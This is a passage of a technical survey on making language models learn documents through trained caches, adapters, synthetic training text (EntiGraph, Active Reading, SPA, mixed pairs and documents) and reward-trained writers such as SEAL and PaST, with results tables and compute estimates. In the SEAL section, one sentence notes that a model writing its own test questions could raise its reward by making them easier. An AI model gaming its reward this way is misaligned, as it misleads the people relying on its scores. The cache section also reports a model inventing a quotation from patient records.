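A cache can stay loaded after the user changes the subject. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested models on general questions with an irrelevant cache loaded. With a cache of patient records, Qwen3-4B gave the Dalai Lama's year of birth as 1955 instead of 1935 and supported this with an invented sentence that it attributed to the records. Asked for a short biography of "John Doe", it described a man with pancreatic cancer.

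In both Qwen and Gemma models, trained caches lowered scores on general knowledge and following instructions more than putting the full text in the prompt did. This qualifies the earlier MMLU result. Caches may do less harm than large adapters, which Laguna and colleagues did not test, but the harm from caches is still substantial.

The training objective explains it. Every training example concerns the text, so the loss never penalises a cache for changing answers to other questions. For an unrelated question $q$ and a cache $C$, the missing requirement is that

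$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid C, q)\big)$$

should be small, meaning that the model should answer as it would without the cache. Longer training did not repair the damage. Nor did an instruction to ignore the document when it was irrelevant.

Laguna and colleagues found two remedies that worked. One is to mix general requests into the training data, using the original model without the document as the teacher for them. This brought a clear improvement even when these requests made up only 1% of the answer tokens. They recommend 5%, because much larger shares made the model worse at answering questions about the document.

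The other remedy leaves the cache unchanged and adds a router, a small program that loads it only for relevant questions. The router compares the user's question with the ten most similar self-study questions and counts it as relevant if the average similarity is high enough. In tests with three long texts, it accepted over 90% of the relevant questions and rejected over 90% of the unrelated ones. A router should also work with an adapter, which is just as easy to switch off, but not with full fine-tuning.

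A router is less likely to help when a question sounds relevant but the text does not answer it. Laguna and colleagues asked questions about other patients and other research papers, so the loaded cache could not contain the answers. With trained caches, the model responded that the answer was missing on at most 10% of the questions. It did so on 36–98% with the full text in the prompt, with no text, or with an ordinary cache cut down without training. If the text is a manual, a question about a product it does not cover will probably get a confident answer. Self-study pairs contain few examples of declining to answer, because nearly every question in them has an answer in the chunk.

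### Practical settings

The successful recipes use very different settings:

| Source | What it trained | Size | Learning rate | Passes over the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kujanpää and colleagues | Adapter for Llama-3-8B | Rank 1,024 | 0.00001 | About 10 |
| Caccia and colleagues | Adapters for Phi-3 and Llama-3.1-8B | Rank 16 | 0.001 | 1,500 steps of 8 examples |
| Laguna and colleagues | Caches for Qwen3-4B | 0.1–20% of the text's length | 0.02 | 1 |
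| Hardalov and colleagues | Caches for Qwen3-8B | 1–50% of the text's length | 0.05–0.1 | 80 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and it varies 10,000-fold across these recipes. Caches can be trained with much larger steps than adapters. The rates in the two adapter recipes also differ 100-fold, and rank probably explains part of this. Each entry of the product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, so at a high rank the same small step in every entry of $B$ and $A$ can add up to a bigger change. Copying a learning rate without matching the rank is therefore risky. A procedure that works for any model is to try several rates and keep the one with the lowest loss on pairs held back from training. Laguna and colleagues did this for Gemma and chose 0.005.

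The learning rate also has to fall slowly enough. When Hardalov and colleagues spread the decay over about three times as many training steps, accuracy on company reports rose from 54.8% to 59.0%. Starting each cache with small updates and prioritizing the least-trained caches brought it to 60.8%.

The number of passes depends on how many pairs there are. Laguna and colleagues generated about 131,000 pairs for each text of about 100,000 tokens and used each pair once. Hardalov and colleagues generated 100 to 200 questions per document and repeated them 80 times, although 10 to 20 passes were often enough to reach 95% of the best result. Raw text can be repeated fewer times. Kujanpää and colleagues found that next-token prediction on the documents worked best with three passes and overfitted after that.

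For an adapter, rank 16 is a starting point that requires few resources. An operator who raises the rank should test the model on unrelated questions as well as on the text, because the largest adapters in the comparison with caches did worse than smaller ones on both.

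## How much to generate and what to mix with the pairs

Training longer on the same pairs or generating new text can raise accuracy, but extra passes over the same pairs eventually stop helping. The highest closed-book scores come from generating far more text than the source contains, often hundreds of times as much, and much of it is not QA pairs.

### What more text adds

Yang and colleagues measured how the amount of generated text affects accuracy, using 265 stories and articles from QuALITY (1.3 million tokens). Continued pretraining on the originals lowered Llama-3-8B's score. They then had GPT-4-Turbo write 455 million tokens about the same texts and trained the model on random samples of different sizes. Training on all the generated text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Accuracy grew log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the text added about the same number of points.

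When accuracy grows log-linearly with the amount of generated text, each additional point takes more text than the last. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used another way of generating text from the same 265 documents. Going from 27 million to 455 million tokens, about four doublings, raised accuracy from 52.3% to 57.0%, or 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, five more points would take nearly twenty times as much text.

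Training on QA pairs brings fast gains at first, but additional pairs alone eventually seem to add little new information. Yang and colleagues saw a very sharp early rise when they trained on 28 million tokens of pairs. Han and colleagues saw the gains begin to level off by 350 million tokens, about 200 times the length of their source text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) also saw gains level off when they scaled up to about four billion words.

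Facts missing from the generated text do not explain the levelling off, at least in the second case. Lin and colleagues had a judge model check whether the generated text contained the answers to 100 test questions. The pairs contained more of the answers than any other kind of text, probably because the prompt called for every question that the document could answer. The model trained on the pairs still scored well below the best model.

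A better explanation is that once every fact has a few pairs, the next pair mostly repeats an earlier one in slightly different words. Repetitive text compresses further, so Tang and colleagues compressed the text that different methods generated from five passages. The pairs shrank by a factor of 9.0, paraphrases by 5.1, and the text from their own method by 4.4.

The levelling off may come later with some generators. In Tang and colleagues' experiment on QuALITY, the score from training on pairs rose from 47.5% at 27 million tokens to 52.3% at 455 million, a slightly bigger gain than their own method's over the same range. This suggests that 350 million tokens is not a fixed limit, though two measurements are too few to show the shape of the curve.

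### Writing about how things are related

If repetition is the problem, the operator needs a supply of prompts that lead to different text. EntiGraph, the method that Yang and colleagues used, gets one from the names and concepts in the document:

1. The generator reads the document and lists its entities, such as people, places, objects and ideas.
2. A program picks two or three of them.
3. The generator reads the document again and writes about how the chosen entities are related in it.
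4. The program repeats this for every pair and for some of the triplets, and the model trains on the results by next-token prediction.

In the ferry notice, the entities would include Marta Velling, the Orrin Sound Line, Haverness, Skell and the *Grey Petrel*. No sentence mentions both Velling and the *Grey Petrel*, so a passage about the two has to state a connection that the notice only implies, namely that the *Grey Petrel* was the largest ship of the line Velling founded. In a longer document, a hundred entities would form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets.

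Paraphrasing has no such supply. Yang and colleagues also rewrote the documents repeatedly with three fixed prompts, but stopped at 38 million tokens because the results were clearly falling behind.

Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical model of why rewriting a document helps even though it adds no facts. They treat the document as a network of $V$ entities. The document states a relation from one entity to another with probability $p = \lambda/V$, so each entity has about $\lambda$ stated relations leading out of it. They assume that a language model trained on the document learns exactly these relations and infers no others.

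At each step, the generator receives two entities, $x$ and $y$, picked at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from $x$ to $y$, the generator writes about the chain, and the trained model learns how $x$ relates to every entity along it. If there is no chain, it learns nothing. Let $q_{ij}$ be the chance that a single step teaches the relation from $i$ to $j$. The chance that the model still hasn't learned it after $t$ steps is $(1-q_{ij})^t$, so the share of all relations it knows is

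$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{1}{V(V-1)}\Big[\,|S| + \sum_{(i,j)\notin S}\big(1-(1-q_{ij})^t\big)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of relations stated in the document.

Every relation has its own rate. Two entities that are close together in the network lie on many chains, so the model soon learns how they are related. Distant ones lie on few chains and take much longer. A made-up example with three equally large groups of relations shows how this bends the curve:

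| Steps | Easy ($q = 0.1$) | Medium ($q = 0.01$) | Hard ($q = 0.001$) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between 10 and 1,000 steps, each tenfold increase adds about 30 points, which looks like log-linear growth. In the full model, growth is roughly proportional to the amount of text at first, then roughly logarithmic, and then it stops.

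It stops because the generator can only write about relations that follow from the document. For a large network, the share that follows is $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the smallest solution of $\rho = e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$. With three stated relations per entity, $\rho$ is about 0.06, so the ceiling is about 88% however much text is generated.

The formula fits the measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mixture of many exponentials can fit almost any curve that rises quickly and then slows down. Yang and colleagues note that other smooth, flattening functions would describe the middle phase as well as the logarithm does. The formula's qualitative prediction, that gains keep shrinking because the easy connections come first, is more useful.

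The generator was a different, much stronger model than the one being trained. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, explains that this was deliberate, because the work studied how to learn efficiently from little text, not whether a model could teach itself. Copying the generator's own knowledge can't account for the whole gain, because GPT-4 scored 51.3% on the questions without the documents, about five points below the model trained on its text.

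### Study strategies

EntiGraph varies the subject of the text but always produces the same kind of analysis. *Active Reading*, the method of Lin and colleagues, varies the kind of text:

1. The generator reads a document and proposes strategies for learning and remembering what is in it.
2. In separate calls, it applies each strategy to the document.
3. The model trains on the results, with 10% general pretraining text mixed in.

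For a Wikipedia article about an engineering award, the generator proposed putting the winners on a timeline, writing a song with their names and associating them with things the reader already knows. The last strategy produced a line linking the winner John Hopfield to the Hopfield network. Such associations probably help a model remember, but they can also lead the generator to add facts from memory, which the prompt doesn't forbid. If a private document is about people who share their names with someone famous, the generator could add facts about the wrong person.

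In a second version of *Active Reading*, the prompt specifies the kind of test to prepare for, such as a trivia competition. The generator first writes questions that might appear on the test, then a general study method for each kind of question.

Lin and colleagues gave each method about four billion words and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the output. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The FinanceBench questions used here are about information in company filings.

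| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| QA pairs | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| *Active Reading*, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| *Active Reading*, told the kind of test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained one did when given the document. It was far behind on the company filings, which are long and full of numbers. Knowing the kind of test helped on the trivia questions and hurt slightly on the financial ones.

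Lin and colleagues later applied *Active Reading* to six million Wikipedia articles and generated a trillion tokens. Training on these tokens raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleWikiQA comes, from 7.3% to 23.5%. That is higher than the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion weights, but far below the 66% that the same method reached on a small collection, so results from a few thousand documents don't carry over to a few million.

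### Seven fixed prompts

The generator may not need to invent a strategy for every document. SPA, a method from Tang and colleagues, uses seven prompts that they wrote themselves, drawing on research about how people learn. Each prompt includes an instruction to stick to the source and produces a seventh of the text. To measure each prompt's contribution, they trained a separate model on 22 million tokens from each one and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages.

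| Prompt | What the generator writes | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Key concepts | Explanations of the main ideas | 79.0% |
| Mind map | An outline that connects the ideas | 81.9% |
| Case study | A case that applies the text | 83.6% |
| Teacher | An explanation in the manner of a teacher | 83.7% |
| Discussion | A conversation between two readers | 84.3% |
| Deep questions | QA pairs that require critical thinking | 84.7% |
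| Implications | Direct and indirect consequences of the text | 85.5% |
| All seven | A seventh of the text from each | 87.7% |

The mixture of all seven prompts beat each prompt used alone, but it was not the best mixture. When Tang and colleagues removed the weakest prompts one after another, the score went up and down between 85.0% and 88.2%, and it was highest with only two prompts left, implications and deep questions. On QuALITY, those two did slightly worse than all seven, so an operator who can't test many combinations is probably better off with the full set.

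Tang and colleagues then compared SPA with other methods, giving each method the same number of training tokens: 120 million for SQuAD, 455 million for QuALITY and 15 million for MultiHop-RAG, whose questions combine facts from several news articles.

| Training text | SQuAD | QuALITY | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5-7B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.31% | 39.27% | 60.91% | 73.16% |
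| Paraphrases | 86.86% | – | – | – |
| QA pairs | 89.63% | 52.33% | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.22% | 85.42% | 84.31% |
| *Active Reading* | 90.25% | 51.75% | 83.33% | 84.44% |
| SPA | 91.27% | 57.03% | 86.64% | 88.36% |

SPA came first every time, though often by very little. The SQuAD test has 974 questions, and SPA's lead there is ten questions over *Active Reading* and sixteen over plain QA pairs. All three scores are close to the 91.38% that the model scored with the passage in view, which leaves little room for differences. The source was only about 30,000 tokens, and the generated text was 4,000 times as long. With that much text about so few facts, almost any sensible method may work. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the generated text and then trained on it.

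The methods differ more on QuALITY. SPA beats QA pairs by nearly five points, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the generator for both. The EntiGraph figure comes from Yang and colleagues' original text, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote, and that should have favoured EntiGraph. When Tang and colleagues tried both generators on QA pairs, at 27 million tokens, GPT-4-Turbo's pairs gave 52.99% and gpt-oss-120b's gave 47.47%. SPA therefore probably beats EntiGraph by more than the 0.8 points in the table. On MultiHop-RAG, where both methods used the same generator, SPA led EntiGraph by 1.2 points with one model and 4.1 with the other.

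The 5.5-point gap between the two generators' pairs suggests that a stronger model may write more useful questions. Han and colleagues' comparison could not show this, because their larger model wrote only the answers.

*Active Reading* did surprisingly badly on QuALITY, below plain QA pairs. To find out why, Tang and colleagues took five of the documents and trained a separate model on the text from each strategy. Some of the generator's strategies worked well, but many left the trained model barely better than before, or worse. Fixed prompts avoid that risk because someone has already discarded the bad ones.

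### Mixing pairs with documents

Han and colleagues asked whether pairs and running text teach different things. They use *synthetic documents* to mean running text that a generator writes from a source, and they compared three kinds: paraphrases, EntiGraph and *Active Reading*. Mixing the three gave almost no improvement over *Active Reading* alone.

Mixing documents with QA pairs worked much better. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, half of the generated text is QA pairs with explained answers and half is *Active Reading* documents. A 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the documents and the answers, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on them. Accuracy on QuALITY rose log-linearly up to 700 million tokens, the largest amount tried, and reached 67.0%, slightly above retrieval. Pairs alone and documents alone had both levelled off by then. Other ratios of pairs to documents, from 1:8 to 8:1,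 did worse than an equal mix.

Their explanation is that pairs mainly teach the model how to recall a fact when someone asks, while documents mainly teach the facts. A pair about a story does both, so the two effects are hard to separate. Han and colleagues separated them by replacing the QuALITY pairs with pairs about the patient records in LongHealth. These contain nothing about the stories, so any benefit on QuALITY has to come from something other than facts about the stories.

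Training on documents about the stories together with unrelated pairs about patients gave better results than training on the documents alone. Pairs about the stories helped even more. So pairs teach facts as well as a skill that carries over from one subject to another. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented biographies that practising questions about some people helped a model answer questions about others.

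The comparison matches the amount of text about the stories but not the total amount, and the model with the patient pairs had twice as much training. Extra training on medical records seems unlikely to improve recall of science fiction by itself, but a control with unrelated documents would have settled the question.

Han and colleagues also compared gradients, the directions in which training on a batch of text changes the weights. Gradients from pairs about two different subjects were nearly parallel, with a similarity of at least 0.94 out of 1, while gradients from pairs and documents about the same subject had a similarity of at most 0.26. This fits their explanation, but it could partly reflect the format, since every pair is a question followed by an answer.

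SPA gives some accidental support for mixing running text and question-answer pairs in equal parts. Its two best prompts on SQuAD were "implications", which produces running text, and "deep questions", which produces pairs.

The generator still chooses what the documents cover, so paraphrases and *Active Reading* vary the style but return to the same topics. *Focal Rewriting* fixes this by adding one of the generated questions to the prompt, with an instruction to focus on it. For the ferry notice, the prompt might combine the strategy "make a timeline" with the question "What became of the old ticket office?" The generator would then have to mention the café, which it might otherwise leave out. An operator can therefore also use the questions already generated for the pairs to steer the documents.

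*Focal Rewriting* made the documents more varied in both wording and meaning. Accuracy also rose more steeply, and the difference became visible above 175 million tokens, roughly 100 times the length of the source. The final score on QuALITY was 68.2%, compared with 67.0% without it. The gain is small, but the method adds only one line to the prompt.

### Why studies disagree about pairs and documents

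These results seem to contradict each other. In some experiments pairs beat documents by a clear margin, and in others they lose badly.

| Study and test | Generator | Amount of text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, SimpleWikiQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 billion words | *Active Reading* ahead by 15 to 18 points |
| Han and colleagues, QuALITY | Llama-3.1-8B | Up to 350 million tokens | Pairs ahead of all three kinds of document |
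| Han and colleagues, QuALITY | Llama-3.1-70B | Up to 700 million tokens | Little difference between pairs and *Active Reading* |
| Tang and colleagues, SQuAD | Qwen2.5-7B | 120 million tokens | *Active Reading* and SPA ahead by 1 to 2 points |
| Tang and colleagues, QuALITY | gpt-oss-120b | 455 million tokens | SPA ahead by 5 points, *Active Reading* behind by 1 |

The amount of generated text explains part of this. Pairs do well early, then their gains slow as more text is generated, so they look worst in studies that generate billions of words. But the amount can't explain all of it, because *Active Reading* outperformed pairs at every size Lin and colleagues tested.

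The choice of generator also matters, though nobody fully understands how. Han and colleagues found that documents improved a lot when a larger model wrote them. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote everything, pairs worked so much better than documents that mixing the two had much less benefit. Lin and colleagues found the opposite for *Active Reading*. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text by the 70-billion-parameter model. They suspect that a model learns best from text close to what it would write itself. The tests also differ, and long stories may be harder to write about than encyclopedia articles.

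The form of the answers is probably the biggest factor. Lin and colleagues' prompt for generating pairs calls for answers "as concise as possible", and one of its examples is the single word "Yes". These pairs were compared with whole paragraphs from *Active Reading*, while Han and colleagues' pairs had explained answers, which work much better than bare ones. The concise pairs did worse than the paragraphs even though SimpleWikiQA, the test, requires short answers.

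This explanation has not been tested directly, which would require a run with explained pairs at four billion words, on the same questions. Until then, the evidence favours explained pairs for a small budget. Once the generated text exceeds about a hundred times the length of the source, an equal mixture of pairs and documents is better, at least if a strong generator can write the documents.

### What the text costs

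Han and colleagues give a rough formula for the compute. A model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to change the weights costs twice as much as the prediction itself. If a generator with $M$ weights writes $D$ tokens and a model with $N$ weights trains on them, the total is

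$$C \approx 2MD + 6ND$$

For their largest run, $M$ is 70 billion, $N$ is 8 billion and $D$ is 700 million:

$$2 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (7\times10^{8}) = 9.8\times10^{19}$$
$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (7\times10^{8}) \approx 3.4\times10^{19}$$

The sum is about $1.3\times10^{20}$ operations, nearly three quarters of them for writing the text. At 1,979 trillion operations a second, the figure they use for an H100 chip, this would take one chip 18.5 hours.

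No real project will finish that quickly. The speed is the chip's advertised peak, and for 16-bit numbers it applies only if half of the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern. The formula also counts one pass over the text, whereas the training made two and added 10% general text. It also leaves out the tokens the generator reads. If the generator reads a 6,000-token story to write 1,000 tokens, reading takes six times as many operations as writing. Software can avoid most of the reading computation by keeping the story's KV cache between calls, but only if the story comes before everything that changes in the prompt. The *Focal Rewriting* prompt puts the story first, while the *Active Reading* prompt starts with the strategy.

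A measured speed gives a better estimate. Yang and colleagues trained a model of the same size at 6,090 tokens per second on eight H100s. At that speed, two passes over 700 million tokens would take 64 hours, or about 510 GPU-hours, excluding generation. A well-tuned setup should be several times faster, but 18.5 hours is best read as a lower bound.

The price of generation depends on the form of the text as well as the amount. Yang and colleagues paid over $5,000 in 2024 for their 28 million tokens of QA pairs, because the generator had to process a whole article for each short output. They found EntiGraph much cheaper overall. Prices have fallen since, and Tang and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4-Turbo.

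Larger models need less text. Han and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models with their full recipe and estimated how much text each would need to match the score it gets with retrieval. The last column applies the cost formula to these estimates, assuming a generator with 70 billion weights.

| Model in training | Generated text, as a multiple of the source | Operations per source token |
|---|---|---|
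| 14 billion weights | 102 | 23 trillion |
| 8 billion | 142 | 27 trillion |
| 4 billion | 177 | 29 trillion |
| 1.7 billion | 813 | 122 trillion |

The smallest model needs by far the most generated text. All four multiples are extrapolations, however. Han and colleagues trained the models on at most 88 million tokens, around 50 times the source, and extended the curves from there. The figure of 813 is the least certain, since it assumes that log-linear growth continues for another four doublings.

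The estimate for a 500,000-token manual and an 8-billion-weight model is 71 million tokens of pairs and documents. Two passes over them at Yang and colleagues' speed would take six and a half hours on eight H100s. A manual full of tables could need more tokens, because all of these multiples come from stories and articles.

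## Rewarding a model for writing useful training text

People chose SPA's seven prompts by judging what good study material looks like. The alternative is to measure which texts a model learns most from, then train a model to write more texts like them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called SEAL. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs with a high score, or reward.

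### Two nested loops

One round of SEAL works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate texts about it. Zweiger and colleagues call each one a *self-edit*.
2. For each candidate, a program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on that text.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage closed-book.
4. The program keeps the candidate whose copy scored highest and throws the copies away.
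5. After repeating this for a batch of passages, the program fine-tunes the original model to write the winning texts when it is given the passages.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, in which a copy of the model learns a passage. The outer loop is the whole cycle, which is meant to make the model better at writing about passages it has never read.

The reward is 1 for the winner and 0 for the other candidates, so only the winners affect the weights. If $T_i$ is the winning text for passage $C_i$, the outer loop changes the weights in the direction

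$$\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(T_i\mid C_i)$$

This is the ordinary gradient for fine-tuning on the winners, so step 5 needs no special algorithm. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two more elaborate algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and found the training unstable. Scores also go out of date, because a text that helps the current model may not help the next version, so each round needs new candidates and new tests.

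The reward requires test questions with reference answers for every passage in the outer loop. SQuAD includes them, but an internal manual usually doesn't. An operator could train the writer on SQuAD and then use it on the manual, since the writer needs no questions after training. Whether the skill would carry over is unknown. Pari told the technology news site VentureBeat that the team had not tested SEAL across entirely new domains. The paper suggests letting the model write its own test questions with the passage in view. This would need some safeguard, since the model could raise its score by writing easier questions.

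### What SEAL achieved on SQuAD

The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which was prompted to list implications of the passage. For the ferry notice, one implication might be that the harbour at Skell needed dredging to stay usable. Each round used 50 passages with five candidates each, and three fine-tuning runs per candidate to average out chance differences, for a total of 750 runs. Scoring one candidate took 30–45 seconds, and a round took about six hours on two H100s. Most reinforcement learning for language models needs far less compute, because the reward comes from a single pass of a scoring model or a simple text match.

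After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the writer on 200 other passages with 974 questions. In one test, the model learned one passage at a time, and in the other it learned all of them together, from five texts per passage. They later published an expanded version of the paper, and *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) quotes revised scores, which come from training all the model's weights instead of an adapter.

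| Training text | One passage | 200 passages, first version | 200 passages, revised | 2,067 passages, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 29.0% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Passage and implications by untrained Qwen | 39.7% | 41.0% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% | 59.4% | 49.2% |
| Passage and implications by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% | 58.2% | 46.4% |

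The reward clearly improved the writer. With the same model and prompt, accuracy on single passages rose by 7.3 points. The evidence for the better-known result, that SEAL's text beats GPT-4.1's, is much weaker. SEAL leads by only about seven questions out of 974 on single passages, and GPT-4.1 is ahead on both larger collections in the revised scores. Reward training seems to have brought a 7-billion-parameter model roughly level with a far stronger writer.

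A better prompt can do as much as the reward. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the single-passage experiment with four other prompts:

| Prompt | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
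| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage gave 49.4%, a higher score than the original prompt reached after two rounds of reward training. Some of SEAL's gain may come from longer texts. In the paper's example, the texts grew much longer over the rounds, and adding the word "long" to the prompt was enough to raise the score by almost ten points. But length can't be the whole explanation, because reward training improved the results of all five prompts. The gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points, with the largest for question-answer pairs, which had started lowest.

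Zweiger and colleagues also tested whether a model can keep taking in new passages, which none of these scores show. They had one model learn a series of passages, each from a new self-edit, and retested it on the earlier ones after every update. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. The reward had measured only performance on the passage being learned, so it did not discourage forgetting.

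### Carrying the skill to new documents

PaST, the method that Tang, Wang and Zhang propose, rewards a different skill. SEAL trains a model to write, while PaST trains it to answer closed-book questions about documents it has already learned. The idea is to do this training once, on some source documents, and then add the result to models that have learned other documents:

1. Fine-tune a model on the source documents, giving weights $\theta_S^{\text{SFT}}$.
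2. Train it further by reinforcement learning on questions about those documents, giving $\theta_S^{\text{RL}}$.
3. Subtract the first set of weights from the second. The difference is the *skill vector*.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the target documents, giving $\theta_T^{\text{SFT}}$, and add the skill vector:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_T^{\text{SFT}} + \left(\theta_S^{\text{RL}} - \theta_S^{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

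The target documents need no test questions and no reinforcement learning. The method works only if the added vector does not disturb what the model has just learned. Tang, Wang and Zhang found that the weight changes from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions. Two random changes to millions of weights would also be nearly orthogonal, so this result alone is weak evidence. Two other findings are more informative: the changes from two separate fine-tuning runs resembled each other, and adding the vector raised scores.

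PaST had a large advantage only on single SQuAD passages. There, the vector raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9% when the training text was implications written by the untrained model. This was 9.9 points above SEAL's main result but only 1.3 above SEAL with the rewriting prompt. With 200 passages, PaST reached 58.7%, half a point above SEAL and slightly below plain training on GPT-4.1's text. With 2,067 passages, it reached 49.2%, the same as training on GPT-4.1's text.

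Longer documents gave PaST a more useful test. On LooGLE, a set of questions about documents that average over 21,000 tokens, the vector raised accuracy from 30.1% to 38.1%. On the first ten of these documents, Tang, Wang and Zhang also compared it with running the reinforcement learning on each target document:

| Method | Accuracy | Reinforcement learning per target document, on eight A100 chips |
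|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 32.9% | None |
| Reinforcement learning, 75 steps | 44.0% | 72 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 steps | 46.2% | 91 minutes |
| Skill vector | 44.6% | None |

The order of the steps mattered a lot. Adding the vector before the model learned the target documents gave 36.5%. Fine-tuning the reward-trained model directly on them gave 30.3%, which was worse than using no reinforcement learning, apparently because the later fine-tuning damages the skill learned from the reward.

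PaST's results support the earlier finding that practice in answering questions about some texts helps a model recall others. Outside question answering, a vector trained on software tools for films raised the average success rate on 20 other tool categories from 21.9% to 32.2%, when the model was given only the tools' names and had to recall how to use them. All the experiments used versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unclear how well the subtraction would work with other models.

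### Why SEAL stops improving

The other methods generate far more than five texts per passage. When Tang and colleagues, who developed SPA, generated more text with the same model and the same 200 passages, SEAL lost its early lead. SEAL scored 58.2% with five texts per passage and 70.7% with 27. At 120 million tokens in total, it reached only 74.23%, while SPA's fixed prompts reached 91.27%, and even paraphrases did better than SEAL.

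SEAL's texts were extremely repetitive. Tang and colleagues measured this by compressing them in the same way as the other methods' texts. A compression program saves space by replacing a repeated string with a short reference to where it occurred before. A hundred copies of "Silt filled the harbour at Skell" would shrink to little more than the size of one copy, while a hundred different sentences about the ferry would shrink only moderately. The compression ratio was 19.2 for SEAL's texts, which shrank to about 5% of their original size, and 4.4 for SPA's. SEAL's sentence structures were repetitive too. When Tang and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, the ratios were 21.2 for SEAL and 6.0 for SPA.

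They call this *diversity collapse*, the narrowing of a generator's outputs to a few repeated patterns, and blame the repeated training on selected texts. A simple calculation shows how fast selection can do this. Suppose the model writes a fifth of its texts in one style, and that a text in this style always beats the others. With five candidates, the chance that at least one has the winning style is

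$$1 - (1-0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

If the model learns to copy the mix of winners exactly, it will write 67% of its texts in that style in the next round, and $1-(1-0.67)^5$, or over 99%, in the one after. Real training is less exact and no style always wins, but this calculation covers only two rounds, the same number SEAL had.

The deeper problem is that the reward scores each text alone. Suppose the exam on the ferry notice has five questions, one on each main fact. One candidate covers everything except the largest ship, the *Grey Petrel*, and scores four out of five. Another covers only the ship and the closure and scores two. The first is the better choice if the model will train on a single text. But if it will train on a hundred, ninety-nine more texts like the first add almost nothing, and the model never learns about the *Grey Petrel*. The reward gives the second candidate no extra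 credit for covering the ship that the first leaves out.

One of SPA's seven prompts is a request for implications, worded almost the same as SEAL's only prompt. Used alone, without any reward training, it scored 85.5% with only 22 million tokens, 11 points above SEAL's best. The most likely cause of the stall is therefore the reward training, not the difference in prompts. The compression ratio doesn't show whether SEAL's texts omit facts or only word them too uniformly, and either would lower the score.

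Rewarding the model also reduced the variety of its output when it could choose its own prompts. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) adapted SEAL so that Qwen3-8B wrote the instruction for its training text and chose some of the training settings. Its instructions quickly became very similar. One version also showed the model the two best and two worst instructions so far. This raised peak accuracy to 45.1%, still below the 50.3% that SEAL reached with the human-written rewriting prompt, and it could make the instructions lose variety even faster. Cheong and colleagues conclude that such a system may need an explicit reward for novelty. Another option would be to score each text by how much it adds to those already generated, though every score would still require a fine-tuning run.

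### When a small budget matters

SEAL shows that closed-book accuracy can be used as a reward to train a model to write text that teaches more per token. For a single collection, though, the reward training is not worth the compute. Two rounds take about 24 GPU-hours on H100s. SPA scored 87.7% with 22 million tokens. At the training speed that Yang and colleagues measured for a model of similar size, one pass over that many tokens takes about eight GPU-hours, plus the time to generate them.

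Reward training is easier to justify if one trained writer serves a very large number of documents and the model has to learn each from a handful of texts. For example, an assistant that takes in short reports as they arrive, with a minute of computing time for each, can't generate thousands of texts about every one. The computing used for reward training would be shared across many reports, and better text would help with each. This advantage is limited to small numbers of texts, because SPA had already overtaken SEAL by 27 texts per passage. With five texts per passage, SEAL still got about two in five questions wrong, so the reports should stay available for lookup. The operator should also try the rewriting prompt before any reinforcement learning, since it doesn't require training the writer and accounted for most of the improvement in SEAL's best single-passage result.

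## Testing recall and reasoning, and choosing between weights and retrieval

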